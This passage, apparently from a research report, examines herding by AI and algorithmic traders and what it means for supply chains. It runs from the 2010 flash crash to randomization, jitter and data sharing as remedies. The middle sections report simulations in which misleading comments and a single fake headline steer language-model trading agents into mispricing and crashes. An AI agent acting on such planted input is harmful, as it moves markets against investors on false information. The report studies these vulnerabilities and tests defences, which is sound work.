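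The cause remains in dispute. CME Group, which runs the exchange where the E-mini trades, replied that the sale was a legitimate hedge and made up 1.3 percent of the day's volume, and less than 9 percent of volume while it was under way. These figures, reproduced by the blog Misunderstood Finance (2010), are correct, but volume is the wrong measure here, as it was for the selling program, because it counts the same contract every time it changes hands. Kirilenko and colleagues compared the sale with what intermediaries were willing to hold. The combined holdings of the high-frequency traders and market-makers never exceeded 6,000 contracts during the four days studied, so a sale of 75,000 needed other buyers, who appeared only at lower prices.

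Kirilenko and colleagues cite other explanations for the crash. One team found signs that trading was one-sided hours before it, and another suspects a breakdown in the usual link between the E-mini and funds that track the same index. The data company Nanex argued that the big seller never placed orders that took the best available price, but a later study found that half of the seller's orders were market orders, which do take that price. The regulators' account isn't fully independent of Kirilenko and colleagues' analysis, since it drew on an early version of it.

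The largest sale came from a single program with a bad rule, rather than from many similar algorithms. The 16 accounts that Kirilenko and colleagues classed as high-frequency traders did behave alike. Each kept its holdings small and got rid of them quickly, and shortly before the pause they sold about 2,000 contracts as prices fell. But their trading related to prices in the same way as it had over the previous three days. An earlier version of the study, by Kirilenko, Samadi and colleagues (2011), concluded that these traders did not trigger the crash but made it worse. They shared a low tolerance for risk, but this evidence does not show that they shared a forecast.

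### Whether AI traders copy one another

Language models could change this by giving many traders the same judgement as well as the same caution. Michael Barr, then the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, warned in February 2025 that generative AI could "lead to herding behavior and the concentration of risk" (Treasury & Risk, *AI's Speed Presents Risks to Financial Markets*, 2025). Experiments by two economists in the Federal Reserve system seem to show the opposite.

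*Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (Hansen and Lee, 2025) repeats another team's experiment with 32 finance professionals, using language models as the traders instead. An asset is worth either 0 or 100. Each trader receives a private signal that is right 70 percent of the time, sees what earlier traders did, and decides whether to buy, sell or do nothing. A trader herds if she ignores her own signal and follows the earlier trades, as diners do in Banerjee's example of two restaurants.

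When everyone knew that the asset's value had changed, the models traded on their own signal 61 percent of the time and the professionals 46 percent. In a second version, traders who received a signal knew that something had happened, but the dealer who set the price did not. The models then traded on their own signal 97 percent of the time and the professionals 51 percent. The professionals herded in about 5 percent of decisions in the first version and 6 percent in the second, and the models never did.

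Some of this restraint was a mistake. In the second version, the dealer's doubt makes the price adjust too slowly, so earlier trades contain information that the price does not, and following them can be the most profitable choice. In one game, the price stood at 62 after four purchases and one sale. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned that the asset was worth 70 with a good signal and 30 with a bad one. A trader who also used the earlier trades would have valued it at 96 with a good signal and 83 with a bad one, and bought either way. In an updated version of the study, Hansen and Lee (2026) gave the models extra guidance on maximising profit. The models then herded in 47 percent of decisions, and their average expected payoff rose from 3.8 to 15.0. A trading firm would presumably give its agents similar guidance.

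The experiments also leave out the kind of herding that shared models would cause. Hansen and Lee excluded model monoculture from their question, and they drew each trader's signal separately. With ten independent signals that are each right 70 percent of the time, six or more are wrong in fewer than 5 percent of cases. If all ten traders rely on one news summary that is right 70 percent of the time, all ten are wrong in 30 percent of cases, even if each follows its own signal and copies nobody. The four models are also old by now, and their reasoning was fragile. When Hansen and Lee used red for good news and green for bad, the share of decisions that followed the signal correctly fell from 98.5 to 51 percent.

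### Shared news, sound and unsound

Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, studied common input directly by giving seven language models the same 64 market scenarios. The scenarios varied the gap between an asset's price and its true value, recent price movements, volatility and analysts' views. For each model, they removed the part of its trades that the price gap explained, because such trades push the price towards its true value. They then measured how closely the remaining parts moved together across the 21 pairs of models.

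The correlation rose with the models' general capability, as measured by two public benchmarks unrelated to trading. Average capability explained about half of the variation between pairs. Whether two models came from the same company made no significant difference. As in the variance formula for averaged errors, some variance remained however many models Ross and colleagues pooled, in this case about half of a single model's variance.

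The result about companies rests on only three same-company pairs, which is very few for detecting a difference, because the seven models come from the paper's list of benchmark scores, which has two models from each of four companies. The 21 pairs also reuse the same seven models, so they give less evidence than 21 separate observations would. Kim and colleagues, with hundreds of models, did find that models from the same company erred together more often. The remainders are also not all errors, since two models that both react sensibly to an analyst's view will look correlated.

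Ross and colleagues next put the models into a simulated market for one asset, whose true value jumped from 100 to 120 and then dropped to 90. Copies of one model traded alongside "noise traders", who buy and sell at random. The price stayed closer to the true value as the share of language models rose. When only language models traded, the average error was 1.33 for Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, 1.69 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 2.10 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. This ranking matched how strongly each model traded on a given gap between price and value. Agreement helped here because all the models had a sound signal and pushed the price in the right direction. However, random traders are an easy standard to beat, and the market included no human professionals.

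Every agent then read eight comments per round, all claiming that the displayed true value was 25 to 30 percent too high. At full participation, the average error was five to seven times that of a market with only noise traders. After the true value rose, the agents inferred from the comments that the asset was overpriced, and sold. Only 42 percent of Sonnet's orders moved the price towards the true value, compared with 54 percent for Haiku and 68 percent for Gemini. With eight neutral comments, all orders from all three models did.

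The comments told the agents to trade on the lower value, which was close to instructing them to make a mistake, and real commentary rarely agrees so completely. Ross and colleagues also ran one model at a time, so they did not test whether a mixture of models would have coped better. Their theory predicts a mixture would not have helped much, because it removes only what the models within each family have in common and leaves the effect of the common news.

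Real fund flows show a weaker form of the same contrast between calm and volatile markets. *Algorithmic Intermediation and the International Transmission of U.S. Monetary Policy* (Toledo, Dimotta Bré and Montes-Rojas, 2026) examines equity flows to 19 emerging markets between 2000 and 2024. After unexpected US interest-rate changes, herding among algorithmic funds was associated with larger outflows, but only when markets were already volatile. Faster trading alone had no comparable effect. Excluding the 2008–09 crisis weakens the finding, so much of it may reflect that one episode.

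### How many agents it takes to cause a crash

Ross and colleagues' agents caused mispricing, and Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, asked how many trading agents it would take to cause a crash. They first tested what three models, GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash, did with a holding of 300 shares. After an unsourced headline about an investigation into the company's accounts, DeepSeek and Gemini always sold and Luna sold 77 percent of the time. When the models sold, they sold all or nearly all of the shares. Without a headline, Luna did not react to price changes, DeepSeek often sold after large falls if it was already losing money, and Gemini often bought.

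Wang and Saxena then built a market for a share worth $100. Some traders buy below that price and sell above it. Liquidity thins when prices become more volatile, as it did in 2010. Each AI agent holds 300 shares, decides once every four minutes on its own schedule, and acts as the model did in the tests. They count a fall of at least 5 percent within the hour as a flash crash.

In a simulated market, one fake headline caused a crash in 2 percent of runs with 100 DeepSeek agents, 30 percent with 150, 92 percent with 200 and all runs with 300. The 300 agents together hold 90,000 shares. The same market fell only 2.6 percent during a sale of 120,000 shares, because that sale was spread over ten minutes, while the agents' orders all arrive within four.

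The threshold rises with the depth of the market. In a market five times as deep, 1,500 agents crashed the price in every run. Wang and Saxena put that number at about 1 percent of the AI trading accounts that the brokerage Robinhood reported in September 2026. The comparison shows scale and is not a forecast, because those 1,500 accounts would all have to trade the same stock on one model's decisions.

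Varying the agents shows which kinds of difference matter.

| Setting | Headline runs that crash, 200 agents | Headline runs that crash, 400 agents |
|---|---|---|
| All agents use DeepSeek | 93% | 100% |
| Three models, a third of the agents each | 92% | 100% |
| Five investor personalities in the instructions | 4% | 100% |
| Headline reaches only half of the agents | 0% | 100% |
| Agents decide every 1 to 10 minutes, each at its own pace | 0% | 13% |
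| Liquidity does not thin | 0% | 100% |

Mixing models barely helped, because all three sell in response to the headline. Spreading decisions over time helped most, although 600 agents with varied timing still crashed the market in 97 percent of runs. The mixture did better when the agents didn't start the price fall, because Luna doesn't sell on price alone. A sale like the one in 2010 lowered the price by 9.2 percent without agents, 17.3 percent with 400 DeepSeek agents and 12.8 percent with the mixture.

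Models also differed in how easily real hoaxes fooled them. All three sold everything in response to the fake 2000 press release about the company Emulex. Luna nearly always held its shares and asked for confirmation when shown the false 2013 report of explosions at the White House, which hackers had posted from a news agency's account. Gemini sold in 96 percent of cases when the post said "the President" but in 28 percent when it named Barack Obama, apparently because the name helped it recognize the hoax. A mixture of models offers some protection when the models disagree about the news, but a firm can't easily know in advance when they will.

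### Trading halts and price limits

Exchanges have two main tools against a run of sales. A trading halt temporarily stops all trades, but traders can still place, change or cancel orders. A price limit blocks only trades outside a band around a recent price.

On 6 May 2010, the exchange's software halted trading for five seconds. It does this when a chain of automatic sales would push the price too far, and trading restarts with an auction. CME Group (2010) said that the pause let traders enter new orders and led to the recovery. The regulators agreed that such a pause gives people time to reassess and algorithms time "to reset their parameters" (quoted in Misunderstood Finance). This is one event, though, and nobody can know what the price would have done without the pause.

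Slowing trading in a share on only one exchange may not stop its price from falling. According to CME Group's account of the incident, the New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in Procter & Gamble, 3M and Accenture between 2:45:52 and 2:50:36, after futures had begun to recover. The shares continued to fall as orders moved to other trading venues, which may have had fewer buyers. The SEC put the declines at about 37 percent for Procter & Gamble and 21 percent for 3M. Regulators responded by testing pauses that apply to a share on every US exchange at once.

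The rule for shares in large companies is now Limit Up–Limit Down. In Wang and Saxena's version, the price can't move more than 5 percent from its average over the previous five minutes, and if it stays at that limit for 15 seconds, trading stops for five minutes. They tested it alongside controls that a broker or trading firm could apply to its own agents. The table gives the average maximum price drop with 400 DeepSeek agents.

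| Control | Fake headline | Sale of 120,000 shares | Crash like 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI agents at all | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Agents without controls | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Exchange limits and pauses | 8.2% | 6.7% | 12.9% |
| Automatic ten-minute freeze on new orders after a sharp fall | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Agent stops trading after a 3% loss | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
| Agent acts on news only if a second source confirms it | 0.1% | 6.7% | 17.3% |

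The exchange's pause never started in the 300 headline runs with 200 or 400 agents. The agents' sales were spread over four minutes, so the five-minute average and the band based on it fell along with the price. Sales that are slow enough can therefore avoid triggering a rule based only on sudden moves.

An agent's response to reaching its loss limit matters as much as the limit itself. When Wang and Saxena made agents sell automatically at a 3 percent loss instead of stopping, 400 of 450 shocks ended with the price down by more than half. Each round of sales pushed more agents past that limit. US rules already require brokers to block orders above preset credit or capital limits, and EU rules require algorithmic traders to be able to cancel all their open orders. Wang and Saxena inspected the code of seven published AI trading programs, and none enforces a loss or position limit outside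 the model.

Even in calm hours, the automatic freeze stopped trading an average of 0.6 times an hour with 400 DeepSeek agents and 2.4 times with 400 Gemini agents. The simulation also overstates how well prices recover, because its buyers always know that the share is worth $100, whereas buyers in 2010 had to judge whether the fall reflected real news.

### What carries over to orders and routes

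In a falling market, following the crowd can be profitable for a while. A trader who sells at $98 as the price falls to $91 does better than one who waits and sells at the bottom, and whoever sold first gains from everyone who sells later. But no shipper at the crowded port gains when nine others follow. Shippers who take a bad route suffer the consequences within days, so they have a reason to leave it. Market crashes are therefore a poor guide to how long a crowd will stay on one route.

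Flash crashes and crowded trades help explain phantom orders. A retailer that fears a shortage gains by ordering before others do, just as a trader gains by selling before others do, and neither rush depends on old information. A model that tells 100 retailers to stock up acts like a fake headline that makes many traders sell. Using several models instead would help little if they all relied on the same report and gave the same advice.

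Forced selling and speed made the market episodes violent, and both are weaker in the movement of goods. Borrowing forced funds to sell in 2007, but lenders seldom force a shipper to divert cargo because its rivals have done so. The E-mini fell and recovered in about 36 minutes, while a purchasing manager who orders weekly has time to question a strange recommendation. But traders could reverse a bad sale within minutes, whereas a container that has sailed for the wrong port will arrive there, so a brief shared error can last much longer in a supply chain than in a market.

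Trading halts work less well when applied to ports. A trading halt keeps the problem from growing while buyers gather, but when a port stops taking new bookings, the ships already at sea still arrive, and the port gains no extra berths during the pause. If only one port stops taking bookings, cargo moves to the next, much as orders for Procter & Gamble shares moved to other trading venues.

The dispute over the size of the 2010 sale does apply to ports. CME Group found the sale small compared with total trading, while Kirilenko and colleagues found it enormous compared with the positions intermediaries could still take on. Likewise, the 5,000 containers diverted after the storm might be a tiny share of what the second port handles in a year but 2,000 more than it can absorb in a day.

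## Damping by randomization and variety

A port can't halt and reopen like a stock exchange, so a cure for crowding has to act before the cargo leaves. Choosing routes at random is one such cure, and it adds little delay. If 50 drivers each flip a coin to choose between the two identical roads, they average 60.8 minutes, against 60 for an even split. For *N* drivers, the coin flips add an average of 40/*N* minutes, which is 4 minutes for ten drivers and about two seconds for 1,000.

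The 34 percent chance that ten shippers choosing at random will overfill one of two ports falls to 3.5 percent when 100 shippers split the same cargo. Randomization therefore suits drivers or parcel firms better than a trade in which a few large shippers move most of the cargo.

Randomization also lets a group respond gradually when each member's decision is all-or-nothing. Suppose each of ten shippers should divert 40 percent of its cargo but has only one ship. If they all round to the nearest whole ship, none diverts, but if each diverts with a probability of 40 percent, about four do. Brooker (2015), in *Jitter*, connects this randomness with dither, the noise that engineers add before rounding a signal so that the errors don't all fall on the same side. Brooker calls randomness "a way to prevent systematically doing the wrong thing" when there is too little information to do the right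 thing.

### Random delay

Jitter is a small random wait. Even machines on separate timers can need it. Floyd and Jacobson showed in *The Synchronization of Periodic Routing Messages* (1994) that apparently independent network processes can become synchronized, and that the change from scattered to simultaneous messages is abrupt. According to Brooker, their remedy was to add randomness to break the loop that synchronizes the processes.

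Programs that retry failed requests have a similar problem. If an overloaded server rejects 1,000 requests and every program waits exactly two seconds, all 1,000 return together. The Amazon Builders' Library article *Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter* recommends random waits for retries and also for scheduled jobs, which tend to arrive in the first seconds of a minute or just after midnight. When Amazon's engineers worked with customers to spread out such jobs, the same work needed less server capacity. A company that replans orders for all its customers on Monday morning could spread them out by assigning each customer a random order day.

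*The Electric Vehicles (Smart Charge Points) Regulations 2021*, in force in Britain since June 2022, require random delays, or jitter, in electric car chargers sold for homes and workplaces. The chargers must have preset charging hours outside the weekday peaks of 8 to 11 a.m. and 4 to 10 p.m. This alone could create a new peak when thousands of chargers start at 10 p.m., so each charger must also wait a random time of up to ten minutes whenever it is about to start charging or change its power. It draws a new delay each time, to the nearest second. Chargers must allow remote changes to the maximum delay and be able to wait up to 30 minutes. The owner can cancel the delay any time.

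If 10,000 chargers of 7 kilowatts each started together, demand would jump by 70 megawatts. With random delays of up to ten minutes, demand climbs by about 0.12 megawatts a second, so power stations have time to respond. Charging starts five minutes later on average, usually while the car is parked overnight.

After ten minutes, though, the chargers still draw the full 70 megawatts. A random delay smooths the rise in a load but does not shrink the load or move it elsewhere. It would do little for the ten shippers if port data are updated once a day, because they would all see the same queue and choose the same port at slightly different times.

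### Random choice among good options

Software that spreads shippers across ports must sometimes recommend an option other than the best one. Suppose road A takes 20 minutes when empty and 100 when everyone uses it, and road B takes six minutes longer than A would with the same traffic. Software that recommends the road with the shorter empty time sends everyone to A, and every trip takes 100 minutes. If it instead picks between the two at random, trips take 60 minutes on A and 66 on B, an average of 63. That equals the average at the user equilibrium, where about 54 percent of drivers take A and both roads take 63 minutes.

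The software needs a reliable list of acceptable options to draw from, which a computing service with thousands of servers may not have. A method that needs less information is to pick two servers at random and send the job to the one with the shorter queue. Mitzenmacher analyzed this method in *The Power of Two Choices in Randomized Load Balancing*, assuming the queue lengths are current. If jobs arrive at a fraction λ of the rate the servers can handle and each goes to a random server, the average time to complete a job, including the wait, is 1/(1 − λ) times the average service time. With two choices, it is 1 + λ² + λ⁶ + λ¹⁴ + … times the average service time, where each exponent is twice the previous one plus two.

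| Servers compared for each job | Time at 90% load | Time at 99% load |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 100 |
| 2 | 2.6 | 5.4 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 3.9 |

The formula is exact only for an unlimited number of servers, but Mitzenmacher's simulations with 100 servers came within a few percent of it at loads up to 95 percent. Nearly all the gain comes from sampling a second server before choosing where to send a job.

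Comparing two randomly chosen servers and sending the job to the one with the shorter listed queue also limits herding. Among 100 servers, the one with the shortest listed queue appears in only 2 percent of random pairs, so it can receive at most 2 percent of the jobs, however old the list is. This explains why the method still worked in Mitzenmacher's simulations with outdated information.

The limit is weaker when there are few options. If each of the ten shippers compares two of four ports at random, the port with the shortest listed queue appears in half of the pairs. It gets five shippers on average, and seven or more about 17 percent of the time. With only two ports, every shipper compares both, so all ten go to the same one.

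### Spread thresholds

Germany once required solar panels to follow the same shutdown rule, which could have caused a blackout. The grid runs at 50 hertz, and the frequency rises when power stations produce more than consumers use. According to Döring, of the consulting firm Ecofys, requirements introduced in 2005 and 2006 made small plants, including solar ones, switch off immediately if the frequency reached 50.2 hertz. Switching off was sensible for a single plant because it removed surplus power, and solar supplied a negligible share of Germany's electricity at the time.

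By 2011, solar plants with a capacity of about 9 gigawatts could have shut down abruptly on a sunny day if the grid frequency reached 50.2 hertz, according to a study cited in *Grid-related ancillary services*, a page from the German economics ministry (BMWi). The reserve for the whole connected European grid could replace only 3 gigawatts, so the shutdown would have turned a surplus of power into a severe shortage. The frequency in Germany had already reached 50.2 hertz during the Italian blackout of 2003 and a European power failure in 2006, before there was much solar power to lose.

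The Bundesministerium der Justiz's *Verordnung zur Gewährleistung der technischen Sicherheit und Systemstabilität des Elektrizitätsversorgungsnetzes* (2012), usually called the System Stability Ordinance, set out the repair. Its preferred method is for inverters to reduce their output gradually as the frequency rises. For inverters that could not do this without being replaced, it lists 16 cut-off frequencies between 50.25 and 51 hertz and requires grid operators to spread them evenly over the affected capacity in each region. An inverter that has switched off must wait at least 30 seconds before reconnecting, which prevents repeated switching on and off. If all 9 gigawatts had used the 16 cut-offs, each step would have disconnected about 0.56 gigawatts, well within the reserve.

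The *Study on the 50.2Hz Problem* (2011) by FNN, Germany's forum for grid technology, estimated that changing the settings on about 315,000 solar systems would cost 65 to 175 million euros. According to pv Europe's *Fact check*, all the larger old systems now have the new settings, and systems built since 2012 reduce their output gradually. Most of the cost came from sending technicians to the sites. A company that runs a shared routing model could use one software update to give each customer a different cut-off for diverting cargo.

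Spreading out the thresholds requires no random draw when a decision is made, so each firm can predict what its own software will do. It helps less with large shocks. At 51 hertz, for example, all the old inverters would still have switched off.

### Whether AI models can randomize on their own

If firms let language models make these choices, the models might supply the randomness. *Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination* (2026) proves that identical copies with identical information need some source of randomness to reach the best result in a game that rewards different choices. Language models choose words partly at random, but *LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning with Representative Agents for Traffic Modeling* (2025) concludes from earlier studies that they cannot reliably carry out a randomized strategy without extra mechanisms.

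Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents*, found out where some models get their apparent randomness. Four agents running one model each decided whether to take part in a task, without communicating. The group's loss was (*f* − 1/3)², where *f* is the share that took part. Agents who each took part with an independent probability of one third would lose 0.056 on average. The first version of the instructions did not ask for a random choice. Most prompts also contained an identifier or a number that had nothing to do with the task, and the researchers varied who received which one. These were the results for GPT-6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash, with 64 groups per model in each condition:

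| What the four agents read | Average group loss |
|---|---|
| A different random identifier or number each | 0.041–0.051 |
| One random identifier, the same for all four | 0.19–0.21 |
| Different identifiers created in the same millisecond | 0.37–0.39 |
| For comparison: independent draws | 0.056 |
| For comparison: nobody takes part | 0.111 |

Both models behaved as though they read the identifier as a number and took part when it fell in the lowest third of possible values. This works as a fair draw if each agent has its own random identifier. When all four agents had the same identifier, they shared a single draw, and 91 percent of Sol's groups and 88 percent of Gemini's were unanimous. Independent choices would have produced 19 and 22 percent. Each agent still took part about as often as before, so a firm that tested one agent at a time would have missed the problem.

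When all agents use the same random draw to decide whether to take part, the expected loss does not fall as the group grows. If they all take part together a third of the time, the expected loss is 2/9 for any group size. If each of *n* agents independently takes part a third of the time, the expected loss is 2/(9*n*), so with 50 agents the shared draw produces 50 times the loss.

Identifiers created in the same millisecond failed for a different reason. They begin with their creation time, so they had identical leading digits, which put them all in the lowest 1 percent of possible values. Sol's agents took part 95 percent of the time and Gemini's 93 percent. Distinct identifiers therefore don't guarantee distinct choices, and many databases and online services use identifiers that start with a timestamp.

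Telling the agents to randomize helped only partly. Ezaki and colleagues instructed each agent to take part with probability one third, independently of the others. With a shared identifier, 61 percent of Sol's groups and 69 percent of Gemini's were still unanimous, compared with the 18 and 40 percent expected by chance. With the same instruction but no identifier, Sol took part in 3 percent of answers and Gemini in none.

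Giving each agent its own random number worked much better. In all 768 answers, Sol, Gemini and a third model, GPT-6 Luna, took part if and only if their number was below one third. The numbers came from ordinary software, which is better suited than the model to producing them. Models don't always use such a number if nobody tells them what it is for. In Ezaki and colleagues' server experiment, giving agents distinct numbers spread out the requests from two models, but Claude Haiku 5.5 ignored the numbers.

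Ordinary programs can also generate the same random numbers by accident. Aerospike's *What is jitter* describes a fault in the Polly library, where many programs started their random-number generators from the same value and so waited for identical times.

If ten shippers' agents all read the same port-closure notice, its reference number could act as a shared identifier. The effect depends on how the identifier is labeled. When agents saw it labeled as a record's number instead of their own, 59 percent of Sol's groups were unanimous, and Gemini's agents mostly stopped taking part. Agents that saw both their own identifier and the shared one used their own, and the loss stayed low. Luna depended less on identifiers, and only 33 percent of its groups were unanimous with a shared one. These were single decisions by groups of four, mostly with one wording of the instructions, so the percentages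 may not carry over to a working logistics system.

### Randomness or different models

Firms could also try to reduce herding by using different models, but this helps only if the models give different answers to the same input. When Ezaki and colleagues showed the same identifiers to Sol and two Gemini models, the models agreed in 91 to 95 percent of cases, compared with 53 percent expected by chance. A group that mixed these models and shared one identifier would probably still be unanimous most of the time, although the researchers didn't test mixed groups. Other models, such as GPT-5.4 mini, tended to check whether the identifier was divisible by three, and agreed less with Sol and the Gemini models. Since models from different suppliers can still give the same answers, a buyer who wants variety would have to run the same cases through each model and count how often they agree.

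Randomization damps herding and oscillation even if every firm uses the same model, provided that each firm randomizes independently. In Wang and Saxena's simulated share market, varied timing had a stronger damping effect than a mixture of models. Independent coin flips also had a stronger effect than a mixture of models when Johnson's agents competed for a scarce resource.

Randomization does little to correct shared errors in quantities. If a shared model makes 100 retailers each order 10 units too many, their supplier receives orders for 1,000 unwanted units. If each retailer then independently adjusts its order by a random amount with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 10, the total is still about 1,000 units too high, and it now also varies randomly with a standard deviation of 100. Only forecasts with different errors can cancel the excess, and the time-series models that Das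 and colleagues compared are too alike to cancel much of it. Random choice also requires a correct list of options. If the shared model wrongly lists a closed port as open, choosing at random between it and one other port sends about half of the shippers to the closed port.

### Who gets the slower option

A random choice between roads A and B gives half of the drivers a trip six minutes longer. Over 250 trips with a new draw each time, most of the unfairness disappears, and about two-thirds of drivers would end up within 48 minutes of the average total of 15,750 minutes. But when a storm closes a port, shippers get only one draw, and those who get the worse route may not get another for years.

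Amazon gives each machine the same delay every time, because engineers can find a fault more easily if it recurs in a regular pattern. Fixed delays would be less fair among retailers, since the one with the longest delay would always order last in a shortage. Britain's electric-car chargers draw a new delay each time, which is fairer but makes faults harder to trace.

People who lose by randomization may switch it off. They have no reason to when the roads are identical, since *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* (2026) shows that picking uniformly at random is an equilibrium in such games, meaning nobody can do better by choosing differently if everyone else picks this way. On roads A and B, however, a driver who always takes A saves three minutes a trip on average. This advantage disappears when 7.5 percent of drivers do it, because both roads then take 63 minutes.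 The average trip still takes no more time than before, so a small amount of opting out does no harm. But A may jam again if all of an app's customers opt out, and a company that competes on speed has a reason to offer them that option.

Regulators have dealt with this by making randomization easy to accept or by penalizing refusal. The charger delay inconveniences owners so little that few have a reason to cancel it. According to Döring, German solar owners could lose their guaranteed electricity price if they did not cooperate with the retrofit, but consumers paid for the work through network charges and a levy. A shipper whose goods arrive three days late because of a random draw would need a better reason to accept the delay than a car owner does.

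Randomizing choices also reduces the advantage of using a good model. Chong and colleagues calculated that users of the stronger model in their game lose their edge once they make up 14 percent of players. If they replace half of their choices with private coin flips, this threshold rises to about 25 percent, but each user's expected gain below it is halved. If half of the players use the stronger model, they have to flip coins about 84 percent of the time to keep any advantage, and if nearly everyone uses it, they can avoid losses only by ignoring it.

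When roads A and B are both empty, as they are at night, choosing between them at random adds three minutes to the average trip and prevents no jam. A routing company could avoid this by randomizing only when many customers ask about the same destination at once. However, it can count only its own customers' requests, not those sent to rivals.

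## Damping by coordination between firms

The ten shippers whose port closed would not need to randomize if each could see what the others had booked. If the second port takes bookings one at a time and posts the running total, the first six shippers fill its 3,000 places, and the other four see that it is full and go elsewhere.

This works only because the shippers book in sequence. If all ten check before anyone has booked, they all choose the same port. The port could instead give each shipper a fixed share of 300 containers, and then nobody would need to know anyone else's plans. To coordinate, firms therefore need either up-to-date knowledge of each other's plans or a rule that divides the capacity, and sharing a model alone provides neither.

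### Sharing sales data, stock and plans

A supplier that sees only orders can mistake a retailer's restocking for a change in what customers want. *The Value of Information Sharing in a Two-Level Supply Chain* (2000), by Hau Lee, Kut So and Christopher Tang, calculates what the supplier gains from also seeing sales data. If a retailer's sales have a correlation of 0.5 from one week to the next and its stock target covers four weeks, its order each week is 1.94 times this week's sales minus 0.94 times last week's. A supplier predicting next week's order from past orders doesn't know next week's surprise in sales, or how much of its response to this week's surprise the retailer will reverse. Sales data remove the second unknown. The variance of the prediction error falls from 4.63 to 3.75 times the variance of a sales surprise, so the typical error shrinks by 10 percent. Lee, So and Tang found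 larger gains when sales were more strongly correlated over time and deliveries took longer. The supplier received all of the direct gain, so it may have to pay the retailer for the data, for example with a discount.

Srinivasan Raghunathan objected in 2001 that the supplier in this model could do nearly as well without the retailer's sales data. If the supplier knows the retailer's ordering rule, it can calculate each week's sales by adding 0.94 times the previous week's sales to the order and dividing by 1.94. It has to guess the first sales figure, but the error from a wrong guess shrinks by about half each week, leaving less than 3 percent after five weeks.

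The objection depends on the supplier knowing the retailer's ordering rule. A retailer that sets its orders with a purchased forecasting model may not know the rule itself, particularly if the model reacts to outside news. Sharing sales data with the supplier is then more useful. Suppose a model used by 100 retailers raises each retailer's order by ten units. The supplier sees 1,000 extra units, but if it also sees that sales are flat, it has good reason to fill the orders from stock and leave its production plan unchanged.

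Estimates of the savings from sharing data vary widely. Gérard Cachon and Marshall Fisher compared a supply chain with and without shared stock data in *Supply Chain Inventory Management and the Value of Shared Information* (2000). Sharing cut costs by 2.2 percent on average and by 12.1 percent at most. Cutting delivery times nearly in half saved 21 percent. The retailers in their comparison faced steady average demand, so the supplier had little to learn from the shared data, which probably explains much of the difference from Lee, So and Tang's estimate.

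Some retailers go further and let the supplier decide when and how much to deliver, an arrangement called vendor-managed inventory. The retailer then no longer turns its forecast into orders, and the supplier can spread deliveries over the week instead of receiving 100 orders on Monday. Cachon and Fisher studied such a programme at Campbell Soup. In simulations with the company's demand data, simple restocking rules cut retailers' stocks by 66 percent without increasing shortages. But they concluded that retailers could have achieved the same savings while still placing their own orders, so the gain came from better rules and more frequent deliveries rather than the transfer of control. The transfer also carries a risk, because one mistake in the supplier's software affects every shop. However, the supplier, unlike any single retailer, sees the total and pays for the excess.

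Joint planning is a milder arrangement, in which the two firms agree on one forecast and each contributes what it knows, such as a promotion planned for March. Weisz, Herold and colleagues, in *A collaborative analytics framework for artificial intelligence-based demand forecasting in supply chains*, measured what a shared data feed adds to AI forecasting. An Austrian snack manufacturer and a large grocery retailer exchanged 36 months of records on 87 products. The researchers made three forecasts of the retailer's orders for January to March 2025 and compared the total errors:

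| Forecast | Trained on | Total error, in units |
|---|---|---|
| Standard statistical method | Manufacturer's shipments | 128,950 |
| Machine learning | Manufacturer's shipments | 148,555 |
| The same machine learning | Retailer's deliveries to its shops | 117,099 |

The retailer's data reduced the machine-learning model's error by 21.2 percent. Without those data, the model did worse than the older method, mostly because its forecasts were consistently too high. The joint forecast beat the older method by 9.2 percent, but the confidence interval runs from a loss of 1.9 percent to a gain of 19.3 percent, so there may be no improvement. The gains were concentrated in high-volume products, and the joint forecast improved on the machine-learning one for only 56 percent of products. The study covers one pair of firms for three months, and two of the researchers work for the company that ran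 the forecasts. It measured forecast errors and not the variance of orders, so it shows that shared data can improve a supplier's forecasts but does not show that they make orders in the supply chain steadier.

*Supply Chain Management in the AI Era*, a statement that drew on 42 researchers and practitioners, doubts that better forecasts save much. Most of the cost of a supply chain is the labour and energy needed to store and move goods, and a forecast of 65.3 units instead of 63.5 doesn't change the order if the product ships in cases of 24. This is a fair point about one retailer, but it can fail when many retailers share a model. If 100 retailers each need 71 units and the model raises the figure to 73, each orders four cases instead of three. A total revision of 200 units then adds 2,400 units to orders, because all the retailers cross the same case-size threshold.

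### Rationing by a record nobody can change today

During a shortage, a supplier can divide its stock among competing retailers by their past sales instead of their current orders. Phantom orders, which exceed what a retailer needs, then don't increase its share, even if every retailer's model recommends them. Data sharing between a retailer and its supplier does little to resolve how the stock should be divided.

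Allocating scarce supply by past sales has drawbacks. If a supplier divides 8,000 units among 100 retailers that each used to sell 100, a retailer whose demand has since doubled to 200 still gets only 80. Retailers also learn that selling more now earns them a larger share later. Cachon and Martin Lariviere found in *Capacity Allocation Using Past Sales* (1999) that this "turn-and-earn" rule leads retailers to sell more in slack periods, which can raise the supplier's profit at the retailers' expense. The incentive to exaggerate therefore moves to periods when capacity is plentiful and exaggeration does less harm.

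US air traffic managers use the same idea when bad weather cuts the number of planes that can land at an airport. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) holds flights on the ground at their origin and gives each a landing slot. It used to assign slots based on the arrival times airlines had most recently reported. If an airline reported that a plane would be an hour late, the plane got a later slot, with the weather delay added to that hour. If the airline reported a cancellation, it lost the slot. Airlines therefore withheld this information, and slots went unused while other planes waited.

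In 1998 the FAA began to test a different rule, ration-by-schedule, at San Francisco and Newark. The FAA assigns slots in the order of the original timetable, regardless of what airlines have reported since. Suppose an airline holds the third and eighth slots and cancels the flight in the third. It keeps that slot and can move its later flight up. If the later flight can't be ready in time, the FAA moves up another airline's flight and gives the first airline the slot that flight leaves, or a later one that opens as other flights move up. Reporting a cancellation now benefits both the airline that reports it and the others.

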